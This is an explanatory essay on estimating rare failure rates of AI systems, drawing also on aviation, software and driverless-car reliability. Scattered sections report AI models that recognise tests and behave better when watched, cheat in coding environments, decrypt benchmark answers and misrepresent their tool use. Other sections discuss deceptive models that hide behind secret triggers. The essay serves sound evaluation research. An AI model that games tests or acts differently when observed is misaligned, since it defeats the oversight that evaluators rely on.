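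A hierarchical model uses results from other tasks to help estimate the failure rate on a task with little data. Suppose the other tasks suggest a failure rate of 5%, and a new task passes all of its 10 tests. The estimate for the new task is 3.3% if the evaluator gives the other tasks the weight of 20 tests, and 0.8% if they get the weight of two. *Fast Bayesian Methods for Uncertainty Quantification in Sparse AI Evaluation* (Ergun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses the lighter weight, equal to two tests. It fits its priors to public evaluation results and then updates them on at most 31 outcomes from the new benchmark. In a competition, the method's squared prediction error was about 25% lower than that of always predicting 50%.

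Borrowing evidence from other tasks is risky when the new task differs from them in ways that affect its failure rate. If a system almost never fails on a thousand ordinary tasks, a hierarchical model may estimate a low failure rate for a dangerous new task after only a few tests without failures. That estimate is right on average over tasks like the ones in the model, but those may include nothing like the dangerous task.

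### Many questions or many attempts

An evaluator who can run 1,000 tests can ask 1,000 questions once each or 10 questions 100 times each. In *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) distinguish benchmark accuracy, a model's success rate on the fixed set of questions, from generalized accuracy, its success rate on the wider population of similar questions. Repeating the same questions can give a precise estimate of benchmark accuracy but not of generalized accuracy.

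Models can also fail in different ways on two tasks with the same average score. NIST's *New Report*, which announced this work, describes two tasks on which a group of models scored about 83%. On questions about simple tables, the models tended to be consistent on each question, but their performance varied more between questions. On questions about logical fallacies, they were less consistent on each question.

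The difference matters for systems that receive the same request many times. The same average failure rate may come from a few requests that fail every time, like System A in its bad world, or from every request failing occasionally, like System B. *Few Trials, Many Metrics* (2026) fits a distribution of success rates across questions from a few attempts at each, and uses it to estimate the chance that k attempts in a row all succeed. When k is much larger than the number of attempts made at each question, the estimate depends heavily on the assumed shape of the distribution.

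Broadwater (2026), in *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling*, tested four models on about 225 safety prompts. In three samples per prompt at the setting that minimises randomness, 81.7% of prompt–model pairs showed no failures. For most prompts, the estimated failure rate settled only after 20 to 50 samples. Failure rates differed by up to a factor of two between models with similar benchmark scores.

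Three samples without a failure are weak evidence about a prompt's failure rate, since the 95% upper bound on that rate is still 63%. A prompt that fails 5% of the time has an 86% chance of passing three times, but only an 8% chance of passing 50 times. Broadwater concludes that such shallow testing systematically underestimates risk. It does so for the individual prompts it labels safe, but its estimate of the average failure rate across prompts is correct in expectation for any number of independent samples.

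### Assumptions that both schools share

Every calculation so far assumes that the tests are independent, that their inputs resemble those in deployment, and that the system behaves the same when tested. It also assumes that the judge detects every failure. Many evaluators use a language model as the judge. If it detects only half of the failures, 1,000 tests with no recorded failures give a bound of 0.6% instead of 0.3%. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) warns against doing statistics on raw judge scores, which it describes as common practice.

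The assumption about inputs rarely holds for safety benchmarks. Kaur compared two of them with 9,089 real user queries and found that prompts within the benchmarks were over three times as similar to each other as to the real queries. The queries came from ordinary use, so this doesn't show that the benchmarks are unlike real attacks. But as with the PAC bound, a run without failures limits the failure rate in deployment only if there is some link between test inputs and deployment inputs.

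Tests that only partly match deployment can still give a weaker bound on the failure rate. If no kind of input is more than 10 times as common in deployment as in testing, the failure rate in deployment is at most 10 times the rate in testing. The bound from 1,000 tests without a failure then rises from 0.3% to 3%.

### Models that recognise tests

A model that can detect when it is being tested may behave differently in use. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, looked for signs of this ability in the internal activity of six open models, using a simple classifier called a probe. Given one real user prompt and one test prompt, the probe correctly identified which was which more than 70% of the time at the best layer of each model, compared with 50% for guessing.

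At least 93.9% of each model's responses contained no sign that it thought it was being tested, and what the probe detected barely predicted what the model wrote. Reading responses is therefore a poor way to tell whether a model recognizes a test. Heidari and colleagues also report that an outside evaluator declined to assess a frontier model's alignment because the model so often stated that it was in a test.

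A model that recognises a test can invalidate the result directly. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes cases in which the model recognised a web-search benchmark and decrypted its answers. The more usual concern is that a model behaves better during a test than it would otherwise.

Several experiments support this concern. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs of one programming environment. When the prompt's first line identified the environment as part of a benchmark of agent behaviour, the rate fell to 7%. For the previous version, Fable 5.1, it fell only from 57% to 53%. This was a few days' work on a single environment, and peralice calls it very tentative. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* describes an earlier experiment on Claude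 Sonnet 4.5, in which researchers suppressed internal features linked to fake or suspicious content. The model then mentioned tests less often and misbehaved more.

A model's behaviour may depend more on what it thinks a test measures than on whether it recognises the test. *HarvestBench* (2026) gives models a farming game in which they can pay to avoid running over animals. When models were told only that they were being evaluated, one reduced its kills from 19% to 10%, while another showed no significant change. When they learned that the treatment of animals affected their score, both killed fewer than 1%.

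Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, found a gap in the opposite direction. They compared how six models handled warnings, restrictions and obstacles during long tasks, in safety tests and in actual use. All six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but naming the correct objective and naming a false one each shifted its success rate substantially, in opposite directions. *The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models* suggests one reason for worse behaviour in tests: a model may comply more readily with a harmful request when it thinks there are no real consequences.

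The size of the effect therefore matters as much as how often models recognise tests, but developers don't always report it. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) examines the published safety assessment of Claude Mythos 5.2. In 43% of audit transcripts, Anthropic's method linked the model's awareness of a test to a concrete choice the model made. According to cheema, the assessment gives little or no estimate of how that awareness changed the model's behaviour.

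The worst case for a clean record is a model that never fails a test it recognises. If it recognises 99% of 1,000 tests, only 10 provide evidence, and the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is 26% instead of 0.3%. If it recognises every test, a dangerous model is as certain to pass as a safe one. The likelihood ratio is then 1, so passing doesn't change the odds that the model is safe, however many tests are run.

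### Could enough test episodes suffice?

Alignment researchers have disagreed about whether very extensive testing could rule out such a model. One side points out that failure only has to be rare enough, not impossible, so testers don't have to find every input that could trigger it. They can instead run the system through many complete episodes, each as long as the planned deployment.

Suppose there are 99 test episodes, and the deployment is statistically just one more episode of the same kind. The 100 episodes could equally well have come in any order, so the chance that only the last one fails is at most 1 in 100. A developer who deploys only after 99 episodes without a failure therefore has at most a 1% chance of passing the tests and then having a failure in deployment. This bound holds for every failure rate and needs no prior, but it applies to the whole procedure, before the tests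 begin. Once the tests have been passed, the chance that the deployment fails still depends on a prior. The procedure also requires a great deal of testing, since the tests last 99 times as long as the deployment.

The other side accepts that the argument holds for failures that occur at random, but not for a model that fails only when it sees a particular sign. The standard example is a model that misbehaves only when it sees the factors of RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that nobody is known to have factored. Testers can't produce those factors, so no test episode shows a failure. Any model trained on text from the internet can use more ordinary signs, such as the date, recent events or evidence of how closely people are watching it.

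The first side replies that testers could remove signs that distinguish testing from deployment by training and testing the system entirely in artificial worlds drawn from a broad prior. If the real world is effectively another draw from that prior, the model can't tell the two apart. The sceptics doubt that a system trained without real data could compete with one that had it, but the first side sees no good reason to rule out that it could.

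Even if the system could compete, its guarantee would be an average over the prior. A million artificial episodes without a failure would put the average failure rate below 3 in a million, with 95% confidence. But if the real world has a prior weight of one in a million, then by the division rule the system could fail there every time and still meet that bound.

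## Estimating failures too rare to sample

After n tests without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n. Justifying a lower figure from the same tests requires an additional assumption. Researchers have tried assumptions about the shape of the tail, how mild failures lead to severe ones, and how a network computes its output. Every resulting estimate is also an average over some distribution of inputs, and the most realistic distribution a developer has is the record of what users have already asked.

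### Replaying past conversations

Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, used that record at OpenAI to forecast how often a new model would misbehave. They took de-identified conversations with an earlier model, cut each one off after a user's message and had the unreleased model write the next reply. A grader model then checked the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. The forecast for each kind was the share of replies that showed it.

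Most forecasts came within a factor of two to five of the rate after release. The largest error for GPT-5.4 was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its browser as a calculator but behaves as if it had run a search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the rate after release was 35.2, about 21 times the forecast. Williams and colleagues attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the simulated software environment and the real one. Without those differences, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. On average, the GPT-5.4 forecasts were no better than assuming that every rate would stay the same as the previous model's, but they were closer for 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of 1.5 or more.

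Replayed conversations also look much less like tests than traditional evaluations do. A detector model classified at least 98.9% of transcripts from traditional evaluations as tests, but only 5.4% of real conversations. Its rate for replayed conversations was within a factor of 2.6 of its rate for real ones. This reduces the worry that a model behaves well only because it recognises a test.

The method still can't estimate the rate of very rare failures, because it has to observe a failure to count it. Williams and colleagues give the example of a catastrophe that occurs once in 10 million conversations. A simulation of 1 million conversations would have about a 10% chance of including one, yet a billion real conversations would contain about 100. The researchers suggest sampling risky conversations more heavily and correcting for the bias afterwards. That would still miss a danger that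 arises only from new abilities that old conversations don't bring out.

### Forecasting from the worst queries

Recording only whether each reply was harmful throws away information. A query that the model refuses 9,999 times in 10,000 looks the same, after one try, as a query that it always refuses. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, therefore measure each query's elicitation probability, which is the chance that a reply to that query shows the unwanted behaviour. Their forecast has five steps:

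1. Draw a test set of queries from the same distribution as the deployment.
2. Measure each query's elicitation probability, p. If the behaviour is one specific output, a single pass through the model gives p. Otherwise, sample many replies and count.
3. Convert each p to a score, −ln(−ln p), which rises with p, and keep the ten highest scores.
4. For each of these, find the share of test queries that score at least as high. Fit a straight line to the logarithm of that share against the score.
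5. Extend the line to a share of 1/n. The score there gives the forecast for the worst of n queries.

The method assumes a straight line in place of the missing data. This means that −ln p for the worst query shrinks as a power of the number of queries. The justification comes from extreme value theory, which shows that under fairly general conditions the far tail of a distribution approaches one of three shapes, and the line is straight for one of them, the Gumbel shape.

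For example, suppose in a test of 1,000 queries, the worst query in 100 has an elicitation probability of 10^(−10) and the worst in 1,000 has a probability of 10^(−8). Each tenfold increase in the number of queries then shrinks the exponent by a fifth, so the forecast is 10^(−6.4) for the worst query in 10,000 and 10^(−5.1), or about 1 in 130,000, for the worst in 100,000.

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, with 100,000 generated queries for each. When they used 900 queries to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all their combinations of models and sample sizes, 72% were. The method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, while a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores underestimated it 72% of the time.

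They also forecast the chance of at least one harmful reply in the whole deployment. That chance can be high even if no single query is dangerous, because small risks add up over many queries. Forecasts made from 1,000 test queries were off by a factor of about 20 on average, compared with about 300 for the simpler method.

The fit uses only ten scores, so it varies from one test set to another. The simulated deployments were at most 1,000 times as large as the test sets. Jones and colleagues expect the line to extend to billions of queries, but generating enough queries to check this would be too expensive. They did not study what happens when the kind of query changes.

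### A perfect fit that fails

In an extended version of the example, one query in 20,000 uses an unusual format that safety training never covered, and the model complies with half of these queries. All other queries follow the line exactly.

| Worst query in | Forecast from the fitted line | Actual elicitation probability |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 10 billion | 1 in 10 billion |
| 1,000 | 1 in 100 million | about 1 in 100 million |
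| 10,000 | 1 in 2.5 million | about 1 in a million |
| 100,000 | 1 in 130,000 | 1 in 2 |

A test of 1,000 queries has a 95% chance of containing none in the unusual format. If it contains none, the line fits every point, and no check on those points can reveal a problem. But a deployment of 100,000 queries will contain about five in that format. The worst query is about 66,000 times more likely to produce a harmful reply than the line predicts. The line puts the chance of any harmful reply during the deployment at about 7 in 100,000, while the true chance is 92%.

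Extreme value theory does not prevent this, because it describes the shape a tail eventually approaches, and here the tail changes shape beyond the range of the test. A test of 100,000 queries would almost certainly include the unusual format, but a developer who can run that test does not need to extrapolate to 100,000. A model trained to misbehave only on a secret trigger would produce the same pattern, with the trigger in place of the unusual format.

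### Reaching severe failures in stages

If failures vary in severity, a sampler can use mild ones to find severe ones. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) do this in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* with a method called RareTrap. One behaviour they study is over-generation, in which a reply is at least 20,000 tokens long (tokens are the word fragments that models read and write).

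RareTrap starts with 1,000 random prompts and keeps the 100 that produced the longest replies, which sets a length cutoff. It then makes random changes to these prompts, accepting a change only if the reply stays above the cutoff, until it has 1,000 prompts again. It keeps the top tenth of those and repeats the process. Each selection multiplies the estimated probability by one tenth. With Claude Sonnet 4.6 at high reasoning effort, the cutoffs rose from 878 tokens to 1,719 and then 8,118, and about a third of the last set reached 20,000. The estimated probability that a random prompt produces a reply that long is therefore 0.1³ × 0.335, or about 1 in 3,000.

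The staged estimate took 3,700 prompts. Plain sampling with that many prompts would find about one such reply on average, so it could also have detected the event, but its estimate would have been much less precise.

RareTrap generates prompts from an explicit formula. It draws 200 random numbers, uses them to pick 40 points in the space where a small "surrogate" language model represents its tokens, and takes the token nearest to each point. Anyone can reproduce this distribution of prompts, and testing the target model only requires sending it prompts and reading its replies.

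With Qwen3-0.6B as the surrogate, the estimated probability of over-generation was 1.3% for GPT-5.4 at its highest reasoning effort. Among ten open models it ranged from 0.13% for Nemotron-3.5-Lightning to 100% for Phi-4-reasoning, which ran past the limit on all 200 prompts. Across all the tests, changing the surrogate shifted estimates by up to two orders of magnitude. For Nemotron-Nano-9B-v2, the over-generation estimate was 0.93% with Qwen3-0.6B and 54.5% when the model served as its own surrogate.

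Eshra and colleagues present their figures as reference measures for comparing models, not as estimates of how often the behaviour occurs in deployment. The prompts are far from ordinary use; the provider's safety filter blocked 73% of those sent to Claude Sonnet 4.6. Eshra and colleagues found that their estimates agreed with direct sampling in the four set-ups where they compared the two, but they do not claim accuracy for much rarer events.

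The staged approach relies on mild failures to guide the search for severe ones. If the failure is an overly long reply, prompts that produce 8,000 tokens are a good starting point for finding prompts that produce 20,000. But if a secret password triggers the failure, the search has no mild failures to start from, because a prompt with half the password gets the same harmless reply as a prompt with none of it.

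### Searching inputs or modelling activations

Importance sampling is a more general way to concentrate on failures. The tester draws inputs from a distribution that makes failures more common, then gives each failure less weight to compensate. Suppose a failure has a probability of 1 in 100 million, and the new distribution makes every failing input a million times more likely. One sample in 100 then fails, and each failure counts as a millionth of a failure, so the average is still 1 in 100 million. The estimate is right on average for any distribution that can produce every failing input. But if none of the sampled inputs fail, the estimate is zero.

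The Alignment Research Center, a non-profit research group, wants to estimate the probability of failure without having to find an input that causes one. Its main worry is deceptive alignment, in which a model with bad aims behaves well until it sees a real opportunity. Hilton (2025), in *Low probability estimation*, gives the example of a model that behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032. The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* proposes basing the estimate on structure inside the network. If a catastrophe requires 20 internal features to be active at once, and each is active on 1 input in 100, treating them as independent gives a probability of 10^(−40), which is far too small to measure by sampling.

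To be useful, such an estimate only has to be accurate enough to distinguish a deceptive model from a benign one. Catastrophic actions are complex, so a benign model should almost never take one by accident. A deceptive model will occasionally mistake a test for a real opportunity, so its probability of taking a catastrophic action should be much higher, even if still tiny.

Wu and Hilton (2024) compared the two approaches in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, using language models with one, two and four layers. Each method estimated the probability that a model's top choice for the next token would be one particular token. They chose tokens with true probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion, and measured those probabilities with 4.3 billion samples. Each method could run the model only 65,536 times.

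The better of the two extrapolation methods, quadratic logit decomposition, works on the activations just before the model's output. It splits each activation vector into two uncorrelated parts, then combines the first part from one sample with the second part from another. This turns 65,536 samples into 4.3 billion artificial ones, but it assumes that the two parts are independent. The other method fits a bell curve to the gap between the target token's score and the top score.

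Both importance sampling methods beat both extrapolation methods. The bell curve was barely better than giving the same answer for every token. Wu and Hilton remain interested in extrapolation because searching is hopeless in some cases. If a network computes a cryptographic hash of its input, nobody can find an input that produces a given 256-bit output, but treating the hash as random gives a probability of 2^(−256). They also point out that developers could train a model to lower its estimated failure probability. With importance sampling this amounts to adversarial training, while extrapolation might offer something new.

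### Obstacles to estimating from internals

The Alignment Research Center sees a fundamental flaw in the most direct way to use a network's internals, which is to model the distribution of activations one layer at a time. Suppose the first layer computes a complicated yes-or-no function of the input, and the second layer computes it again and checks whether the two answers match, which they always do. An estimator that can't analyze the function treats the answers as independent coin flips and puts the chance of a match at 50%.

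Modelling all the layers together leads to a dilemma. If a network is equally likely to never fail or to fail on exactly one of N inputs, and nobody can tell which, a sensible estimate of its failure rate is 1/(2N). An estimator limited to activations that some input could produce can't give a figure above zero without in effect finding the failing input. An estimator that also allows impossible activations will wrongly predict failures in any network that checks its own consistency. Accurate estimation for arbitrary networks is also at least NP-hard, so the centre hopes only for estimates that use all the information that went into training the network.

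The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* describes a shift in 2025 to the more concrete goal of beating random sampling at understanding a network's outputs. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) achieved this for simple networks with random weights and normally distributed inputs. Its method passes summary statistics of the activations, such as means and covariances, from layer to layer. The paper proves that, for networks of width n and fixed depth, this method can reach a given small error about n times faster than sampling, ignoring constant factors. In experiments with networks of width 256, the method was sometimes over 100 times more efficient than sampling, and its advantage grew as the event whose probability was being estimated became rarer.

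The theorem bounds the error averaged over the random choice of weights. It is therefore a prior-averaged guarantee in which the hypotheses are networks, and the error on an unusual network can still be large. Training produces very unusual networks, and the Alignment Research Center (ARC) had already warned that treating a trained network as a random one would give a terrible estimate. David Matolcsi, a former ARC researcher, has examined several further obstacles to ARC's programme in a sequence of posts. According to ARC's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, those posts predate much of what is now central to the work.

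### Scoring an estimate of a rare event

Squared error is useless for comparing such estimates, because an estimate of zero for an event with a probability of 1 in a million has an error of only 10^(−12). Wu and Hilton used the Itakura–Saito loss, which depends on the ratio r of the true probability to the estimate:

r − ln r − 1.

An estimate that is ten times too low has a loss of 6.7, and one that is ten times too high has a loss of 1.4. For a factor of 1,000, the losses are about 992 and 5.9. Penalizing underestimates more heavily makes sense when a low estimate could lead to the release of a dangerous system, while a high one would cause only a delay or an unnecessary investigation.

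An estimate of zero has an infinite loss, and importance sampling often returns zero. Wu and Hilton avoided this by adjusting each method's estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities, which nobody would know in practice. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, designed a loss that a small constant ε keeps finite at zero. It integrates the distance between t and the true probability, weighted by (t + ε)^(−α), as t moves from the true probability to the estimate. The exponent α is adjustable. At α = 1.5, the loss penalises overestimates and underestimates by the same factor about equally, and a larger α penalises underestimates more. With ε = 0 and α = 2, it is the Itakura–Saito loss.

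The choice of α can reverse the ranking of methods. Parulekar and Liu developed a staged sampler that works on activations instead of prompts. At α = 1.5, their sampler beat every earlier method on the one-layer and four-layer models and tied with quadratic logit decomposition on the two-layer model. At α = 2, quadratic logit decomposition won because it tends to overestimate, especially for the rarest events. Among flawed methods, the loss can favour one that overestimates, although reporting the true probability always scores best.

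Parulekar and Liu also point out that their 4.3 billion reference samples contain only about four cases of an event with a probability of one in a billion, so the "true" probability is itself uncertain by about half. They add that their sampler can find activations that no real prompt produces. They call its results diagnostic evidence and "not certified bounds on harmful behavior under arbitrary deployment prompts".

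### Which inputs the average covers

Even a perfect estimate of a tiny failure rate is little help in predicting what an adversary could find. Suppose prompts are 20 tokens long, with each token picked at random from a vocabulary of 50,000, which gives about 10^94 possible prompts. If the model fails on a fraction of 10^(−40) of them, an adversary needs to find only one of about 10^54 failing prompts.

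As with ordinary tests, an estimate still gives a useful bound on the failure rate in deployment if no prompt becomes much more common there. But if an adversary keeps sending the same failing prompt, that prompt becomes 10^94 times as common and the bound is useless.

If a model is deterministic, an average failure rate below the probability of the least likely prompt is a worst-case guarantee, because even one failing prompt would make the average at least that high. In this example, the estimate would have to rule out a failure rate of 10^(−94). That amounts to verifying every input, which Yao showed to be coNP-complete.

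Wu and Hilton suggest a less demanding use, in which testers could choose a distribution wide enough to give some weight to every input the model might receive, and define catastrophe so strictly that no model would cause one by accident. Even a very small estimated probability would then suggest that the model sometimes causes one deliberately. But the Alignment Research Center points out that a deceptive model might cause a catastrophe only once it sees the answer to a cryptographic puzzle, such as factoring RSA-2048, that it predicts someone will solve. That answer has almost no weight in the testers' distribution, however likely it is to appear in the world. The centre hopes eventually to build estimates that account for any information the model has about the inputs it will receive.

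## Operating records and the least favourable prior

Long before anyone tested language models, engineers who certify aircraft and nuclear reactors had to deal with failures too rare to sample. Their main statistical evidence is an operating record, a count of hours or miles with few or no serious failures. They have developed a way to use a prior when they can defend only part of it.

### A billion hours

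Civil aviation's target of less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours is reasonable. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, point out that a system that only just met it would still have about a 10% chance of failing at least once in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years, and an aircraft has many such systems. By the rule of three, showing this rate with 95% confidence takes 3 billion hours without a failure. In continuous operation, that is about 340,000 years for one test system, or 34 years for 10,000.

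A Bayesian needs a similar amount of testing. Littlewood and Strigini show that, as with the uniform prior in the earlier example, an observer who starts with no opinion must see a billion hours without a failure to have even odds of a billion more. To have even odds of a million hours without a failure after a test of only 1,000 hours, the observer must believe nearly the whole claim before the test begins.

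Also in 1993, Butler and Finelli examined two ways around this in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. The first is to fix each fault as it appears and extrapolate the improvement. In one program they analysed, each repair cut the failure rate by a factor of about four. At that pace the program would meet the aviation target after 23 repairs, but finding the 23rd fault alone would take about 340,000 years. Littlewood and Strigini warn that a bad fix can make a system less reliable by any amount, and the only way to test a fix is another long run without failures.

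The second way is redundancy. Suppose separate teams write three versions of a program, a majority vote decides the output, and each version fails once in a million executions. If the failures are independent, at least two versions fail together about three times in a trillion executions. But when Knight and Leveson ran 27 separately written versions on a million inputs, the versions failed together far more often than independence predicts. According to Littlewood and Strigini, one reason is that some inputs are hard for every team to handle correctly.

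Tests of ordinary length can't show that such joint failures are rare enough. In an example from Butler and Finelli, assuming independence gives a joint failure about once in 10 billion hours, while the true rate is once in 10 million hours. At the true rate, a test lasting 100 years would have a 92% chance of showing no joint failure.

Regulators have responded differently. The aviation guidance of the time set no numerical limit for software errors and relied on good development practice. British nuclear guidelines barred assessors from assuming that safety-critical software fails less than once in 10,000 demands. *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (Littlewood and Strigini, 2011) returns to the subject and denies that one numerical limit applies to every system. It argues that fast computers have made very long simulated tests practical, so the limit may now be whether the test equipment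 can be trusted to generate realistic inputs and detect every failure.

### The worst prior that fits

Testing alone can't establish such low failure rates, so the argument also has to rely on a prior, and few assessors can justify a complete one. In conservative Bayesian inference, the assessor states only what they can defend, such as 90% confidence that the failure rate is at most some value ε. The method then considers every prior consistent with that statement and reports the worst conclusion any of them gives after the data are in. Infra-Bayesianism uses sets of priors in a similar way. Wald's least favourable prior, by contrast, is fixed before the data arrive.

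Suppose the assessor wants to claim that the failure rate is at most p, which is larger than ε, after n independent tests without a failure. The worst prior follows in four steps:

1. A system with failure rate x passes all the tests with probability (1 − x)^n, so a clean record favours low rates over high ones.
2. The 90% of the weight at or below ε supports the claim wherever it lies. It gains least from the record if all of it is exactly at ε.
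3. The other 10% lies above ε. Any part of it at or below p would support the claim too, so the worst prior puts it all above p. The record counts least against it if it is only just above p.
4. The worst prior therefore has two points. The odds in favour of the claim start at 9 to 1, and the clean record multiplies them by ((1 − ε)/(1 − p))^n.

If ε is 1 in 100,000, p is 1 in 1,000 and n is 1,000, the odds rise from 9 to about 24, so the assessor can be 96% confident in the claim. A more conventional prior that also fits the assessor's statement might spread the 90% evenly below ε and the 10% evenly above p. This gives 99.996% confidence, which leaves almost 1,000 times less doubt. As before, the extra confidence comes from putting most of the doubtful 10% on high failure rates, which nothing in the assessor's statement justifies.

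The worst prior depends on the question. After 1,000 clean tests, the earlier priors that gave a 90% chance that a system never fails put the chance of a failure in the next million uses at 0.01% or 9%. The worst such prior puts the other 10% at about 7 failures per million uses and gives 9.9%. After a million clean tests, spreading that 10% evenly over failure rates from 0 to 1 gives about 1 in 18 million, while the worst prior for that case gives 2.6%.

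The same starting point gives a simple upper bound on the expected failure rate. In *Probabilistic Model Checking of Robots Deployed in Extreme Environments*, Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2018) prove that with 90% of the weight on zero, the expected rate after n clean runs is at most about 0.04/n. They tested the method on a simulated underwater vehicle with a true 1 in 100,000 chance of catastrophe each time it was in an unsafe state. After 49 missions the estimate was 3.2 in 100,000, which is too high, but only by a factor of about three.

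### Miles without a death, and with one

The best-known application is to driverless cars. Human drivers in the United States had about 1.09 fatal events per 100 million miles in 2013. The RAND Corporation calculated that driverless cars would have to cover 275 million miles without a fatality to show, with 95% confidence, that they were at least as safe.

Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, redid the calculation with the two-point prior, setting ε at a hundredth of the human fatality rate. An assessor who is already 90% confident that the cars are that safe needs 69 million fatality-free miles to be 95% confident that they are at least as safe as human drivers, while one who starts at 10% needs 476 million.

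Zhao and colleagues also extended the method to records that contain failures:

| Fatalities in the record | Fatality rate to be shown, per billion miles | Miles needed with a uniform prior | Miles needed with the worst prior (90% confidence at the start) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.9 | 275 million | 69 million |
| 1 | 4.12 | 1.15 billion | 3.88 billion |
| 43 | 8.72 | 6.40 billion | 78.9 billion |

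A single fatality reverses the comparison because it changes the worst prior. With a clean record, the worst prior puts the 90% at ε. After a death, it puts the 90% at the lowest possible failure rate, because a nearly perfect car would hardly ever kill anyone, so the death is strong evidence against that rate. The assessor therefore also has to state a floor for the failure rate. Zhao and colleagues use 1 in 10^15 per mile, reasoning that even perfect software can't prevent every burst tyre.

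Nobody can measure the floor, but it has a large effect. Raising it to 1 in a trillion would cut the requirement after one fatality from 3.88 billion miles to about 2.2 billion. With no floor, the worst prior could put the 90% on a car that never fails. One death would then reduce that 90% to zero, and no later mileage could restore any confidence.

### Doubts about independence

All these figures assume that each mile or test is independent of the others. In *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, Salako and Zhao (2022) let the assessor doubt this by adding a second unknown to the model, the probability that a failure is immediately followed by another. If that probability is higher than the ordinary failure rate, failures come in clusters.

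The extreme case is a system that either always fails or never does, much like System A. Once it passes one test it will pass the rest, so a million successes are no better evidence than one. Suppose an assessor is 75% confident that the failure rate is at most 1 in 100,000, wants to claim that it is at most 1 in 10,000, and gives 1% weight to the possibility that failures are clustered. The worst prior puts that 1% on an all-or-nothing system with an overall failure rate just above 1 in 10,000. Confidence in the claim rises to about 97.5% after 50,000 clean tests but falls to 0.3% after a million.

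Counterintuitively, good results destroy confidence here because the worst prior keeps the trusted 75% at a failure rate of exactly 1 in 100,000, and a system with that rate would almost certainly have failed at least once in a million tests. Most assessors would conclude that the rate was even lower, but their initial statement doesn't justify that conclusion. If they can defend a 75% chance that the system never fails, confidence rises to 98.7% and stays there. An isolated failure among many successes can also help in the long run, because it rules out the all-or-nothing system.

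Even a small doubt about whether tests are independent can greatly raise the upper bound on a failure rate. In one of Salako and Zhao's examples, 100,000 tests without a failure give a 99% upper bound of 4.7 in 100,000 if the tests are independent. With a prior weight of 0.35% on clustered failures, the bound rises to 1 in 10. They suggest that tests might all succeed together because the inputs happen to be easy or the checking procedure misses failures. A model that recognises tests and behaves well in them would produce the same pattern.

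### Waymo's 271 million miles

Waymo's analysis of its driverless taxis covers 271 million miles through June 2026, a record almost as long as the one RAND asked for. Slashdot's *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%* (2026) quotes the company's main result, 841 fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had. Loupia's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles* (2026) reports a wider gap for pedestrians and cyclists, and Carscoops' *Waymo Says Its Cars Are Involved In 95% Fewer Serious Crashes Than Humans* (2026) reports a 95% reduction in serious crashes.

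This is strong evidence about common crashes. The figures imply about 185 injury crashes where human drivers would have had about 1,026. If crashes are independent and the human figure is exact, the uncertainty due to chance gives a range of 79% to 85% for the true reduction. No plausible prior would change that range much.

A larger uncertainty is whether the comparison with human drivers is fair. Hughes (2026), in *IIHS Claims Waymos Are Safer Than Human Drivers If You Squint*, notes that crash data are much harder to sort through for driverless cars than for human drivers. But an outside study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety also found that Waymo's cars crashed less often. Over about 50 million miles, it found 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers, a reduction of 68% (TechSpot, *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers*, 2026).

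That 68% reduction is an average over cities that differ widely. The reduction was 76% in Phoenix and 71% in Los Angeles but only 35% in San Francisco, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Study finds lower crash rate for Waymo vehicles in San Francisco* (2026). The headline of Carscoops' *Waymo Crashes 68% Less Than Humans, Then You Reach Austin* (2026) suggests that Austin was another exception. A company that expands into new cities can't assume that it will achieve the same average reduction there.

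Rare conditions can differ from the average far more than cities do. Suppose one mile in 10,000 runs through some unusual road layout, and the cars have an injury crash there every 1,000 miles, a rate over 250 times the human average. Over 271 million miles, this would cause about 27 injury crashes and lower the overall reduction by less than three percentage points, so the cars could have this weakness and still show an 82% reduction.

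Some weaknesses don't show up in crash counts. If several cars from one fleet drive into a freeway construction closure but hit nothing, the count doesn't change, even though the same mistake could be deadly at a closure with workers on the road.

When several cars make the same mistake in the same place, their miles are not independent. Human drivers misread a road closure for their own separate reasons, but cars with the same software are likely to misread it together. The problem is more extreme than the one Knight and Leveson found, because their programs had different authors. The correlation matters little for ordinary crashes, which are spread over many places and causes. It matters most for a fault that has no effect until an event reaches the whole fleet at once, such as a faulty map or a citywide power cut. Until that event occurs, the fleet's record looks the same with the fault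 as without it, however many miles it covers.

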